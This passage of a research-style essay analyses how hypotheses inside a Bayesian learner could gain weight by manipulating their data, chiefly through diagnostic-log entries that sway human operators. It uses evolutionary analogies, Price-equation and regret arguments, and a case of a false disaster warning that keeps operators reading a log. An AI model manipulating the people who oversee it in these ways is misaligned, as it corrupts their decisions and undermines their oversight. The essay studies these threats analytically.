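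The proof by Bakkeren and colleagues also covers spatially structured environments, but it concerns an invader that is rare everywhere. These results can differ from it without contradicting it, because a single cell on a plate can grow into a locally dense colony. A striking log entry is like such a colony, because it has a strong effect even though its author has little weight overall.

### What happens to the accuracy of the forecasts

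A manipulator can gain weight while its own forecasts get worse. The next table uses the same model with u = 1/8 and lists average log scores in nats per round, where values closer to zero are better.

| Manipulator's weight | Chance of the event | Manipulator's score | Rivals' score | Mixture's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 12.5% | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 10% | 21% | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.54 |
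| 50% | 56% | −0.69 | −1.23 | −0.78 |
| 90% | 91% | −0.30 | −1.91 | −0.32 |

At a weight of 50%, the manipulator scores much worse than it did when nobody read its entries, because the event has become harder to predict. It still gains weight quickly because its rivals score even worse. Similarly, carriers of the toxic-gas gene breathe worse air than their ancestors did but outbreed their neighbours.

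The damage here is temporary, unlike the damage from the gas. Once readers nearly always follow the manipulator's suggestions, the event is almost certain and the manipulator forecasts it well. By the time the manipulator's weight reaches 90%, the mixture is more accurate than it was at the start.

Competing manipulators can do more harm. Suppose each round has eight possible outcomes and would be fully predictable if nobody interfered, so a good forecaster would lose nothing. Two manipulators, A and B, each have half the weight. Their log entries promote different outcomes, and readers follow A in half the rounds and B in the other half. Each manipulator gives its own outcome a probability of 1/2 and each of the other seven 1/14.

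Whichever outcome occurs, one manipulator gave it a probability of 1/2 and the other gave it 1/14. The mixture gave it the average, 2/7, and so loses log₂(7/2), or about 1.8 bits. (A bit is the loss from giving a probability of 1/2 to what happens.) A learner with no information would give each of the eight outcomes the same probability and lose 3 bits. The manipulators have therefore raised the learner's loss from zero to more than half of that.

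An even contest like this does not last if readers follow each manipulator in proportion to its weight. After one round, the manipulator whose outcome occurred has seven-eighths of the weight, so readers follow it seven times out of eight. Within a few rounds, it usually has nearly all the weight. If it keeps assigning its outcome a probability of 1/2, the mixture's loss settles at 1 bit a round. If it raises that probability as its weight grows, the loss falls towards zero. But if readers kept following A and B equally often whatever their weights, the mixture would keep losing at least 1.8 bits a round on average.

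The most pessimistic form of the argument is that the learner ends up dominated by hypotheses that make events as hard as possible for the mixture to predict, so long as some hypothesis can predict them. The examples support this only while hypotheses are still competing. Once one manipulator has nearly all the weight, the mixture's predictions nearly match its own, so the mixture can predict whatever the manipulator can. The loss continues only if new manipulators keep gaining weight or readers keep dividing their attention.

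Bayes' rule offers one guarantee that holds even when hypotheses influence the data. Since no weight can exceed 1, the mixture's total log score can never fall behind that of any hypothesis by more than the logarithm of 1 divided by that hypothesis's prior. For a prior of 1%, that is 4.6 nats over the whole of history. But the guarantee compares forecasters only on the data that occurred. It doesn't limit how much easier the data might have been to forecast if nobody had read the log.

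### Can a hypothesis do anything?

In probability theory, a hypothesis is an event, or a set of ways the world might be, so it is fair to object to careless versions of the argument that a hypothesis cannot do anything. But a working learner has to calculate each hypothesis's forecasts. If the hypotheses are varied enough, each may be a separate piece of code that does other things besides returning a probability, such as printing a message. Bayes' rule describes only the forecasts, so it does not rule out these other effects.

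The argument therefore applies only to some learners. In the coin-drawing example, the three hypotheses are just the numbers 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. One short program could apply Bayes' rule to all of them, and none has any output of its own besides its forecast. A collection of large forecasting programs, each with its own log, is much closer to what the argument describes.

People who make this argument often say that a hypothesis "wants" a better score, as shorthand for an effect of selection. Programs whose outputs change the data in their favour tend to gain weight, so the heaviest programs are more likely to show that behaviour. They don't need to represent their weight as a goal, just as the mouse variant in *Evolving to Extinction* spreads without any aim.

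Bayes' rule has no mutation, so it cannot build a manipulator in small steps, and the argument requires one to be among the hypotheses from the start. It might be a program that plans, with a model of its readers and of its own weight, or a simpler program that has the right habits by luck. Luck is less plausible when the effect depends on human readers, because a program can easily predict random numbers it has generated itself, but predicting what people will do after reading them is much harder. Luck would suffice more often if the learner had to forecast the contents of the log directly.

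### Would a better design solve the problem?

Another reply is that the fault lies in a badly built system, not in Bayesian learning. Bayes' rule makes no mistake in the worked example, because the manipulator forecasts the event better than its rivals and a learner that gave it no weight would be less accurate. Giving manipulators a prior of zero would require identifying them in advance and abandoning the principle that every logically consistent hypothesis deserves some credence.

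Removing the log would close this side channel, but the operators could no longer use it to check the system. A log that actually made the programs understandable might instead help prevent manipulation, because readers could see what an entry was for. This seems plausible for blatant stock tips but less so for text that influences readers without their noticing. Information could also leak in other ways, because any physical device that computes has effects besides its official output. For example, an EEG can record the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull.

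A partial fix can still help a good deal. In the model above, when readers are unlikely to act on an entry, the gain is roughly proportional to the square of the probability that they do. If readers acted on entries a tenth as often, a rare manipulator's gain would fall about a hundredfold. With a penalty of 0.001 nats a round, its threshold would rise from 1.7% of the weight to about 17%. Operators could get much of this benefit by waiting to read the log until the learner had scored the relevant forecasts.

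Even with every side channel closed, hypotheses could still influence their data if people act on the mixture's forecast, as in the earlier coin example. This case is less clear-cut because the same number has to influence people and earn a good score. Log entries aren't scored, but a forecast exaggerated to influence people loses points whenever the exaggeration proves wrong.

A hypothesis can also influence its data without human readers. Some learning systems choose which data to collect next, for instance by looking for the questions on which they are most uncertain. A hypothesis whose outputs affect that choice might steer the system towards questions whose answers it predicts better than its rivals do. This is often good, because the hypothesis can gain only by capturing something about the world that its rivals miss. It becomes a problem when the hypothesis itself produced the facts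 that the questions are about.

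## Does selection reward making the world more predictable or less?

The manipulators described above gain weight by bringing about events that their rivals consider unlikely. One might instead expect a process that rewards accuracy to favour hypotheses that make the world simpler by pushing people into routines, since a forecasting system would be nearly perfect if everyone who used it did the same thing every day.

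Selection within a single Bayesian learner mostly doesn't reward making the world more predictable, because raising every hypothesis's score equally leaves the weights unchanged. Such a reward is more plausible when each learner has its own data and some further process chooses among learners. The biological theory of multilevel selection, in which selection acts within and between groups at the same time, explains why the two cases differ.

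### Free-riders on an easier world

In a hypothetical example, a learner answers questions in pairs, an opening question and a follow-up. People act on its opening answer, and their actions can make the follow-up easier. One hypothesis, the simplifier, distorts the opening answer in a way that leads to an easier follow-up. The distortion lowers its score by 0.1 nats, but the easier follow-up raises it by 0.5 nats, so its total for each pair is 0.4 nats higher than if it had answered honestly.

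Another hypothesis gives honest probabilities for the opening question and the same probabilities as the simplifier for the follow-up. This free-rider also gets the 0.5 nats, but it doesn't lose the 0.1 nats that the simplifier loses on the opening question in each pair. Even if it starts with a thousandth of the simplifier's weight, it catches up after about 70 pairs.

*Partial Agency* makes this argument about neural networks, and its author, the AI researcher Abram Demski, extended it in the comments to Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian learning that treats every computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs larger priors. In Demski's version, the simplifier can influence people only while it has enough weight to shift the learner's combined forecast. The free-rider gains on it until its weight falls below that level, and the data then become hard to predict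 again. A simplifier could stop losing weight to the free-rider by not distorting its answers whenever its own weight was too low to matter, but it would then no longer simplify anything.

A commenter suggested that the free-rider problem comes from an assumption built into many learning algorithms, that each data point is independent of the others. An algorithm that assumes this cannot credit one answer with making the next question easier. Demski at first agreed, but then pointed out that Solomonoff induction has the same problem without making that assumption. Bayes' rule scores a hypothesis only on its forecasts, regardless of how much influence the hypothesis had on the learner's predictions at the time. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, keeps track of which action the system took, so it can reinforce an action whose reward comes only later.

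The argument depends on the list containing a suitable free-rider. A list of all programs contains one, which is the simplifier's own code changed to give honest opening answers. If that change made the program 100 bits longer, its prior would be 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller, but by gaining 0.1 nats a pair it would still catch up in about 700 pairs. Demski accepts that manipulators might matter in practice if they are much simpler than their rivals, even if they lose in the end.

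A shorter list might contain no other program that can exploit the easier question. The simplifier would then make the world easier only for itself and gain weight like any other manipulator. *Partial Agency* makes a similar exception for a part of a network that plans for itself, because the other parts may know too little to benefit from its strategy.

### How groups change the result

Evolutionary biologists faced a similar puzzle about altruism, behaviour that reduces an animal's own reproduction and increases that of others. Within any group, altruists should lose out to neighbours who accept help and give none. According to the theory of group selection, altruism could spread anyway because groups with many altruists would grow faster or survive longer. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies, Martins and Nomura (2026) describe how critics in the 1960s persuaded many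 biologists that this would require restrictive conditions, such as small groups with little migration between them. From the 1970s, researchers reopened the question by studying selection at several levels together.

An invented example shows how both effects can operate at once. Each individual has a baseline fitness of 5. An investor loses 1, and everyone in the stream, including the investors, gains 3 times the fraction of the stream that invests. There are two streams of ten individuals, one with nine investors and the other with one. The last column shows what happens if all twenty share one stream instead.

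| | Stream A | Stream B | A and B together | One pooled stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors at the start | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Average fitness of investors | 6.7 | 4.3 | 6.46 | 5.5 |
| Average fitness of free-riders | 7.7 | 5.3 | 5.54 | 6.5 |
| Descendants | 68 | 52 | 120 | 120 |
| Investors after one generation | 88.7% | 8.3% | 53.8% | 45.8% |

Free-riders beat investors by 1 in each stream, so investors lose share in both. Investors still rise from 50% to about 54% overall, because most of them are in stream A, which leaves more descendants. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In the pooled stream, investors and free-riders benefit equally from the investment, and investors fall to about 46%.

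If the two streams stay apart, the investors succeed only temporarily. Stream A outgrows stream B, but free-riders keep gaining share within stream A. Investors peak at about 67% of the total after seven generations and are back below half after fifteen. Their advantage lasts only if the population mixes and then separates again into unequal groups, or if there are groups that contain only investors.

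### The Price equation

Biologists separate the two effects with the Price equation. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory, derived it in the early 1970s. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, sets out the derivation. Let qᵢ be parent i's share of the population, wᵢ its fitness divided by the mean fitness, and zᵢ the value of some trait. If the offspring of parent i have an average trait value of zᵢ + Δzᵢ, the new average for the population is:

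Σᵢ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ)

Subtracting the old average, Σᵢ qᵢzᵢ, and using the fact that relative fitness always averages 1, gives:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures the effect of selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to be fitter. The average, E(wΔz), measures systematic differences between parents and offspring, such as those from mutation. Iacovacci's formula for the change in mean fitness, given earlier, is the case where the trait is fitness itself.

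*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) explains that Bayesian updating corresponds to the selection part of the Price equation. Updating changes a hypothesis's weight but not the hypothesis itself, so E(wΔz) is zero. The weighted average of any fixed property of the hypotheses, such as code length, therefore changes by that property's covariance with relative likelihood.

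The equation also works if i stands for a group instead of an individual. *The Price Equation Program* gives the version for a population with two types:

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

Here p is the share of one type within a group and w is the group's relative fitness. Cov(w, p) is now the effect of selection between groups, and E(wΔp) is the effect of selection within them.

In the example, stream A has an average fitness of 6.8 and stream B has 5.2, against an overall mean of 6. Selection between the streams adds 5.3 percentage points to the investors' share, and selection within them removes 1.5, for a net rise of 3.8. In the pooled stream, there are no group differences, so selection between groups adds nothing, and selection within the stream removes 4.2 points.

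The Price equation follows from definitions, so it cannot predict how a population will evolve. Gardner cites critics who compare it to a footballer saying that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that a child learning the game needs to be told that, and that the equation is useful because it gives a general definition of selection.

### Relatives or groups?

Biologists can divide the same total in another way, called kin selection. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, states that a helpful trait spreads if:

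br > c

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to those around it, and r is relatedness, a statistical measure of how much helpers tend to be surrounded by other helpers. In the example, the average investor is in a stream with 82% investors and the average free-rider is in one with 18%, so r is the difference, 0.64. Multiplying r by the benefit of 3 gives 1.92, which exceeds the cost of 1. Investors gain whenever r is above one third, so streams with eight and two investors are just unequal enough for them to gain (r is 0.36), but streams with seven and three are not.

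Gardner concludes that kin selection and group selection describe the same process, and that biologists spent decades arguing over nothing. But Martins and Nomura found that, of 68 studies that discussed whether the approaches are equivalent, 53 either said that it depends on the case or accepted that they are mathematically equivalent but thought the explanations differed. Only three rejected equivalence.

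One qualification that matters for learners is that a positive between-group effect in the Price equation does not show that group membership made any difference. Suppose the nine individuals in one stream and the one in the other are good forecasters rather than investors, with a fitness of 6 instead of 5, and have no effect on anyone else. The equation would still attribute 64% of their gain to selection between streams, because most of them are in the same stream.

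Contextual analysis, an alternative method, estimates separately how an individual's fitness depends on its own trait and on the make-up of its group. It gives effects of +1 for the trait and 0 for the group for the good forecasters, and −1 and +3 for the investors. Gardner objects that this method treats the individual as the unit of selection, so it doesn't measure group selection in the traditional sense. It is still the better method for finding out whether learners do well because they influenced their data, since the Price equation alone doesn't separate influence from skill.

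### One stream for everyone, or one each

A Bayesian learner scores all its hypotheses on the same data, so they form a single group. Selection between groups therefore can't offset the simplifier's disadvantage, so the free-rider wins.

At the other extreme, each learner has a stream to itself. An investor keeps the full benefit of its contribution because there is no free-rider in its stream to exploit it. Its fitness is 5 − 1 + 3 = 7, while a free-rider's is 5. Starting from equal numbers, investors rise to 58% in one generation.

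Biological studies also suggest that cooperation depends on how types are sorted into groups. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* explains that grouping similar individuals makes each group more uniform, which leaves less room for selection within groups and more for selection between them. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* examines the extreme case of cooperators that destroy themselves. The Price equation predicted that these cooperators would disappear if they were spread evenly across subgroups. They could persist when the mean population size of a subgroup was below about 1.5, because most subgroups then held only one type.

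Groups can also form on their own. In the simulations in *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*, individuals formed colonies, and selection within colonies tended to work against altruists. Altruism could therefore spread only if selection among colonies favoured it strongly enough.

Forecasting systems have separate streams if each one serves its own users and can influence what they do. A company that trained many such systems and kept those with the best scores might select systems that had made their users more predictable, even if nobody intended it. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* makes the same point about human organisations, where rewarding whole groups favours behaviour that helps the group whether or not anyone understands why. The company could weaken the effect by moving systems between environments during training, as one experiment has done,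 so that a system no longer receives the data it has shaped.

The distinction between shared and separate data also applies to evolutionary algorithms, which copy the best-scoring programs with small changes. A commenter on *Partial Agency* suggested that such algorithms would favour programs that make later data easier to predict, but later withdrew the argument. If all programs face the same data, those that did nothing to simplify it benefit as much as those that did. The suggestion would be more reasonable if each program had its own stream of data.

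If each system is a mixture of hypotheses, the company's choices favour systems that simplify their data, while Bayes' rule favours free-riders inside each system. In the paired-question example, a simplifier that starts with a thousand times the free-rider's weight still has about 87% of their combined weight after 50 pairs, but only about 4% after 100. A company that compared its systems every 50 pairs might therefore select for simplifiers that would have lost almost all their weight if it had waited longer.

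### Spite

Biologists call behaviour spiteful if it harms both the individual responsible and others. A hypothesis that manipulates the data so that its rivals predict them badly is spiteful in this sense only if the manipulation also lowers its own score, for instance by using computing time.

Suppose some individuals are spoilers instead of investors. Each spoiler loses 1 and doesn't harm other spoilers, but everyone else in the stream loses 3 times the spoilers' share. The spoilers' share of a stream grows when it is above a third and shrinks when it is below. The next table shows the share of each type after one generation, starting from 50% overall.

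| Arrangement | Investors | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled stream | 45.8% | 53.3% |
| Two streams, with nine and one | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| A separate stream for each individual | 58.3% | 44.4% |

When hypotheses share a stream, spoilers increase their share even though they reduce mean fitness from 5 to 3.75. Separate streams favour the investors, because a spoiler alone in a stream lowers its own fitness without harming any rivals.

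Spoilers gain only because the harm does not affect them. If it affected everyone in the stream equally, spoilers would lose 1 and gain nothing on their rivals. Gardner notes that relatedness can be negative and that this insight led to a theory of how spite evolves. Relatedness is negative when an individual resembles those it affects less than it resembles a random member of the population. In Hamilton's rule, harm is a negative benefit, so multiplying it by negative relatedness gives a positive value.

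Spite can have free-riders too. Suppose a manipulator gives up 0.01 nats a round to cause an event that most of its rivals do not predict. A hypothesis that also predicts the event but does nothing to cause it will gain 0.01 nats a round on the manipulator. Disruption usually has fewer free-riders than simplification, because simpler data help most of the hypotheses on the list, while an unexpected event helps only those that predicted it. When the manipulator has to give up nats for either one, disruption is therefore more likely than simplification to raise its posterior weight on a shared stream, although a long enough list will contain free-riders on both.

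Demski notes that genes that harm rivals, like the toxic-gas gene described earlier, are limited because a gene has few ways to affect organisms it isn't in, and those organisms usually evolve countermeasures. A hypothesis whose outputs reach many people may face fewer obstacles, because one action can change the data for all its rivals.

### Selection against the good of the group

Free-riding alone can also damage a species. *Evolving to Extinction* describes a hypothetical gene complex that copies DNA perfectly. Its carriers avoid harmful mutations, and through sexual reproduction their descendants can still acquire beneficial ones that arose in others. The complex spreads until every member of the species has it and no new mutations occur. When the climate changes, the species cannot adapt and dies out.

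The essay also uses sex ratios to compare the strength of selection among individuals with that of selection among groups. If mothers in one group each have two sons and two daughters, while those in another each have one son and three daughters, the second group will have 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren. But where sons are rare, each son fathers more children on average, so a mother who has extra sons leaves more grandchildren. Selection among individuals therefore favours equal investment in sons and daughters. Humans have roughly equal numbers of each, which suggests that selection among individuals is far stronger than selection among groups in this case.

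Some genes distort the sex ratio directly, like the mouse variant described earlier. The University of Rochester describes a family of genes that skew it the other way by killing sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so later generations are mostly female.

### Multilevel selection as hierarchical Bayesian inference

In a 2019 paper on multilevel selection, Czégel and colleagues extend the match between Bayes' rule and the replicator equation to populations with groups. The Bayesian counterpart is a hierarchical model, in which a hypothesis has more than one level. For example, someone might choose one of two bags and draw a coin from it, and the learner has to infer both the bag and the coin. The prior for each combination of bag and coin corresponds to the share of the population in a given group and of a given type. A bag's likelihood is the weighted average of its coins' likelihoods, just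 as a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members.

One generation of the two-stream example fits this scheme if we divide each fitness by 10 and treat the result as a likelihood:

| Combination | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor in stream A | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.5025 |
| Free-rider in stream A | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.0642 |
| Investor in stream B | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.0358 |
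| Free-rider in stream B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.3975 |

The two investor rows add up to 0.538, as before. The rows for stream A add up to 0.567, its new share of the population. Czégel and colleagues measure the size of a group by the number of individuals in it, which lets these sums work as probabilities.

In some hierarchical models, the lower level makes no difference once the learner knows the upper one. The evolutionary counterpart is a group whose members all have the same fitness, which depends only on the group. Selection within the group stops, and Czégel and colleagues call its members "frozen". The cells of a healthy body come close to this. *Evolving to Extinction* points out that cancer cells outcompete the body's other cells for a while, and that multicellular organisms can exist only because they have strong mechanisms for suppressing this competition.

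Czégel and colleagues also interpret the origin of new kinds of individual, such as multicellular organisms, as Bayesian model comparison. A Bayesian can compare whole models by their evidence, or marginal likelihood, which corresponds to mean fitness in evolution. On this interpretation, smaller units combine into a larger one if this raises their average fitness. But mean fitness alone does not determine whether investors spread. In the two-stream example, mean fitness is 6 whether the streams are separate or pooled, yet investors become more common in one case and less common in the other.

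The correspondence is exact for any single round of selection, and the Price equation holds exactly however one divides a learner's hypotheses into groups. Over several rounds, frequency dependence weakens the analogy, as it does for populations without groups. For example, once investors fall to 88.7% of stream A, their fitness there drops from 6.70 to 6.66.

The analogy is even looser when learners have separate data. A hierarchical model scores every combination of bag and coin on the same tosses, so no combination can gain from easier tosses. When a company compares learners on separate streams, a learner can score better by forecasting well or by having easier data. This comparison can reward simplification, but it is not an application of Bayes' rule.

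Groups of organisms also grow automatically when their members leave more offspring, whereas the weights inside a learner always add up to 1. A learner with easy data does not become larger or more common unless someone copies it, gives it more users or discards its competitors. In another biological process, temporary groups dissolve and their members regroup at random. Czégel and colleagues leave this process for future work. It has no natural counterpart among hypotheses either, because Bayes' rule never moves them from one learner to another.

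## Does having the true hypothesis in the prior prevent gaming?

The strongest reply to the worry about manipulation relies on a hypothesis that states the true law behind the data, including how people react to forecasts and log entries. This hypothesis can free-ride on every manipulator on the list, forecasting the results of each manipulation without sacrificing anything to produce them. No rival can expect to gain on it, and the learner's mixture will eventually forecast almost as well as it does.

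However, having the true hypothesis in the prior protects the accuracy of the forecasts but doesn't stop hypotheses from influencing the data, so a hypothesis that manipulates the data and correctly predicts the effects can keep its weight. It is also hard to include a true hypothesis in the prior when that hypothesis must describe the learner too.

### Why a rival cannot expect to gain on the truth

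Let the history be everything that happened before a given round, including past observations, the mixture's past forecasts and whatever the programs wrote in their logs. Given this history, the next observation x has a true probability p(x). The true hypothesis forecasts p(x), and a rival forecasts r(x). The rival's odds are its weight divided by the true hypothesis's weight. Bayes' rule divides both weights by the same average, which cancels:

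new odds = old odds × r(x) / p(x)

Since x occurs with probability p(x), the expected new odds are:

Σₓ p(x) × old odds × r(x) / p(x) = old odds × Σₓ r(x) ≤ old odds

The sums include only observations that can occur, so the rival's probabilities for these add up to 1, or to less if it assigns some probability to impossible ones. A quantity is a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value, and a supermartingale if its expected next value is no higher than its present value.

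Suppose someone watches the odds and stops when they have grown at least K-fold, or after n rounds if that hasn't happened. The expected odds at the stop are at most the starting odds. Since odds are never negative, the chance of stopping because they grew K-fold is at most 1/K. Otherwise the expected odds would exceed the starting odds. This holds for every n, so the chance that the odds ever grow K-fold is at most 1/K. This result is called Ville's inequality.

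The proof doesn't require independent observations or a source with fixed probabilities. The data can depend on past forecasts and log entries, because these are part of the history. If a log entry makes an event more likely, p(x) rises, and so does the true hypothesis's forecast.

In the earlier coin example, a program that made the coin land heads 99% of the time gained 0.64 nats per toss over a rival that forecast 50%. It gains nothing over a hypothesis that accounts for the program's influence and also forecasts 99%. If the program overstates its influence and forecasts 99.9%, it loses an average of 0.014 nats per toss relative to that hypothesis.

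The same argument applies to all the rivals together, because the sum of their odds is also a supermartingale. So the chance that the true hypothesis's weight ever falls to 1/K of its starting value is at most 1/K.

### How much the mixture can lose

The limit on the mixture's total loss, mentioned earlier, also takes only a few lines to derive. Multiplying a hypothesis's forecasts for each thing that happened gives its probability for the whole record. The mixture's probability for the record is the average of these, weighted by the priors. If the true hypothesis has prior w, then:

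m(record) ≥ w × p(record)

−ln m(record) ≤ −ln p(record) + ln(1/w)

The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds the true hypothesis's by at most ln(1/w), whatever the data. The same kind of bound holds for any hypothesis on the list. But when the hypothesis is true, the mixture's expected excess loss in each round is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. These expected losses can't cancel across rounds, and their total is bounded, so they must shrink to zero.

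If the true hypothesis has a prior of 1%, the mixture's total expected shortfall is at most 4.6 nats, so at most 460 rounds on average can have an expected shortfall of 0.01 nats or more. With a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total is at most 69 nats and the limit is about 6,900 rounds.

### Manipulators that forecast as well as the truth

Neither bound penalises a manipulator whose forecasts are correct. In the earlier model of the diagnostic log, readers brought about the manipulator's chosen event with a probability equal to the manipulator's weight, and otherwise the event happened one time in eight. Suppose the manipulator and a second hypothesis each start with 1% of the weight. The second hypothesis forecasts the readers' behaviour correctly but writes nothing in the log. All other hypotheses always forecast 1/8.

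The manipulator and the silent hypothesis make identical forecasts, so the ratio of their weights never changes. They start with equal weight, and as the other hypotheses lose theirs, each ends up with half the total. Readers then follow the manipulator's entries half the time, and the event happens in 56% of rounds. If the manipulator had started with four times the silent hypothesis's weight, it would have ended up with 80% of the total.

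In terms of its forecasts, the manipulator is itself a true hypothesis, so Ville's inequality protects both of them equally.

Having the true hypothesis in the prior does make a difference when manipulation lowers the manipulator's own score, because the silent hypothesis benefits from the manipulation without that loss. It gains on the manipulator at any weight, so there is no longer a threshold above which manipulation is worthwhile. But catching up can take a long time. At the earlier loss of 0.001 nats a round, a silent hypothesis that started with 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the manipulator's weight would need about 69,000 rounds.

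### What would have happened otherwise

In the example with two equal hypotheses, even the best possible forecast eventually scores 0.31 nats a round worse than it would have if nobody had read the log. The bound on the mixture's shortfall doesn't include this loss, because it compares the mixture with the true hypothesis, which forecasts the same disturbed data.

Researchers in online learning, who study algorithms that make decisions round by round, have the same problem with a measure called regret. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed alternative, such as taking the same action every time. The usual definition uses the alternative's loss in the situations that the algorithm's past actions produced.

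Arora, Dekel and Tewari argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) that regret, which compares an algorithm with alternatives in the situations it faced, loses much of its meaning when the environment reacts to the algorithm's actions. Suppose that after a certain action, every option in the next round is as bad as possible. An algorithm that repeats this action forever does as badly as possible in every round after the first, yet it has almost no regret, because no alternative would have done better in the situations it created.

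They propose policy regret instead, which lets the environment react to the alternative:

policy regret = loss from the actions taken − loss if the best alternative had been followed from the start

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. Suppose an algorithm has probability q > 0 of taking a particular action first. In some environment, starting with that action leads to a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the algorithm does next, and starting with any other action leads to no loss. The algorithm then loses q per round on average after the first, while repeating a different action would have led to no loss. Its ordinary regret is zero, because the current action never affects the current loss.

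Frequency dependence can have a similar effect. The algorithm EXP3 keeps a probability for each action and adjusts these probabilities as losses come in. Arora and colleagues describe an environment that sets each action's loss equal to the probability EXP3 gives it, much as the pests in the earlier example attacked whichever plant was more common. EXP3 drifts towards choosing all actions equally often and keeps losing at a steady rate. If any single action had been repeated throughout, the average loss would have shrunk towards zero.

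Better guarantees are possible if the environment reacts only to the last few actions. Arora and colleagues have the algorithm repeat each action for a block of rounds and learn from the average loss. After the first few rounds of a block, actions from before the block no longer affect the loss, so the average mostly reflects the loss from repeating the action. If an algorithm's ordinary regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, the policy regret of its block version grows as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the ordinary regret is 1,000 and the policy regret of the block version is 10,000.

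A forecasting system's operators could run a similar test by reading the log in some months and not in others, then comparing how predictable the data were. This would work only if the effects of reading wore off quickly.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it does not. With the payoffs used earlier, suppose the opponent cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move. A player who always cooperates earns 3 a round and has no policy regret, because always defecting would earn only 1 a round after the first. But their ordinary regret is 2 a round, because defecting in any single round would have earned 5 in that round. A player who always defects has no ordinary regret, but their policy regret is 2 a round after the first.

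Bayes' rule also cannot test a hypothesis's forecasts for situations that never arise. Suppose a hypothesis makes the same forecasts as the true one as long as the operators keep reading the log, but forecasts a disaster if they stop. If they believe it and keep reading, its odds against the true hypothesis never change. Even if the prior gives the true hypothesis half the weight, the false warning can still determine what the operators do.

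### When the law includes the learner

Both bounds assume that some hypothesis on the list always gives the true probabilities. Past forecasts cause no difficulty in principle, since a hypothesis can take them as input. The current forecast is harder to handle because it is an average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, including the true one's.

Suppose a machine reads the mixture's forecast for a coin before each toss. It makes the coin land tails if the forecast probability of heads is at least 50%, and heads otherwise. A hypothesis intended to be true starts with 1% of the weight, and the other hypotheses always give heads a probability of 90%. At first, the mixture's probability of heads is far above 50%, so the coin lands tails. The intended hypothesis predicts this with certainty, so its weight relative to the others grows tenfold with each of these tosses.

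After two tosses, the hypothesis has just over half the weight. If it forecasts tails again, the mixture's probability for heads drops to about 45%, and the machine produces heads. If it forecasts heads, the machine produces tails. The hypothesis was true only while it had too little weight to affect the outcome, and now any forecast it made would be wrong.

A related problem is that a learner running many programs does more computation than any one of them. A law that includes the learner may therefore require more computation than any program on the list can do. Solomonoff induction considers all programs but is not computable. A review comment on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a 2020 essay by Mark Xu, points out that Solomonoff induction therefore cannot exist in any of the universes it can learn about.

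Game theorists study a version of this difficulty called the grain of truth problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players who repeat a game indefinitely while learning each other's strategies end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain much by changing strategy alone, if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. But each player's strategy is a best response to that player's own beliefs, so the list of strategies the players consider possible has to include the best responses to beliefs about that same list.

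*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reviews the history of the problem, including a small example from Kalai and Lehrer that worked. The example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a list of possible strategies. Each strategy cooperates until a set round or until anyone defects, and defects forever after that. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, some strategy on the list is a best response.

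There are impossibility results for larger lists. Dean Foster and Peyton Young used games such as matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A rational player randomises only when both choices have exactly equal expected payoffs. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs, exact ties almost never occur, so both players choose predictably. They then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions.

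### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles, which avoid this kind of circularity. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that programs can query about other programs, including ones that use the oracle. A query tests whether the chance that a program outputs "heads" is greater than a given number. The oracle returns yes if the chance is higher and no if it is lower. If the two are equal, it may return either answer at random.

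The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output heads than tails, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Any fixed answer would be false. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs heads half the time, and the oracle's answers are consistent with the program's behavior.

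The same repair works for the coin machine if it queries the oracle about whether the mixture's probability for heads is above 50%, instead of reading the forecast directly. After two tosses, the true hypothesis gives heads a probability of about 10%. This brings the mixture to exactly 50%, so the oracle may answer at random. If it answers yes about 90% of the time, the coin lands heads about 10% of the time, as the true hypothesis forecasts. The repair depends on the machine being unable to detect an exact tie. A machine that read the exact forecast and always chose tails at 50% would still have no true hypothesis.

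*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to construct a large class of environments in which Bayesian agents can encounter other Bayesian agents of equal power. Wyeth and colleagues found that this work had not correctly stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. Their class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply to it because the oracle can make payoffs tie exactly, and because the class doesn't allow arbitrary random changes to the payoffs.

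For players who don't know what game they are playing, Wyeth and colleagues use a different rule, Thompson sampling. A player picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, then picks again. Ordinary Bayesian players might never learn the game because they wrongly believe exploring is too dangerous. A player using Thompson sampling sometimes ignores such beliefs, so it can test warnings like the one about closing the log.

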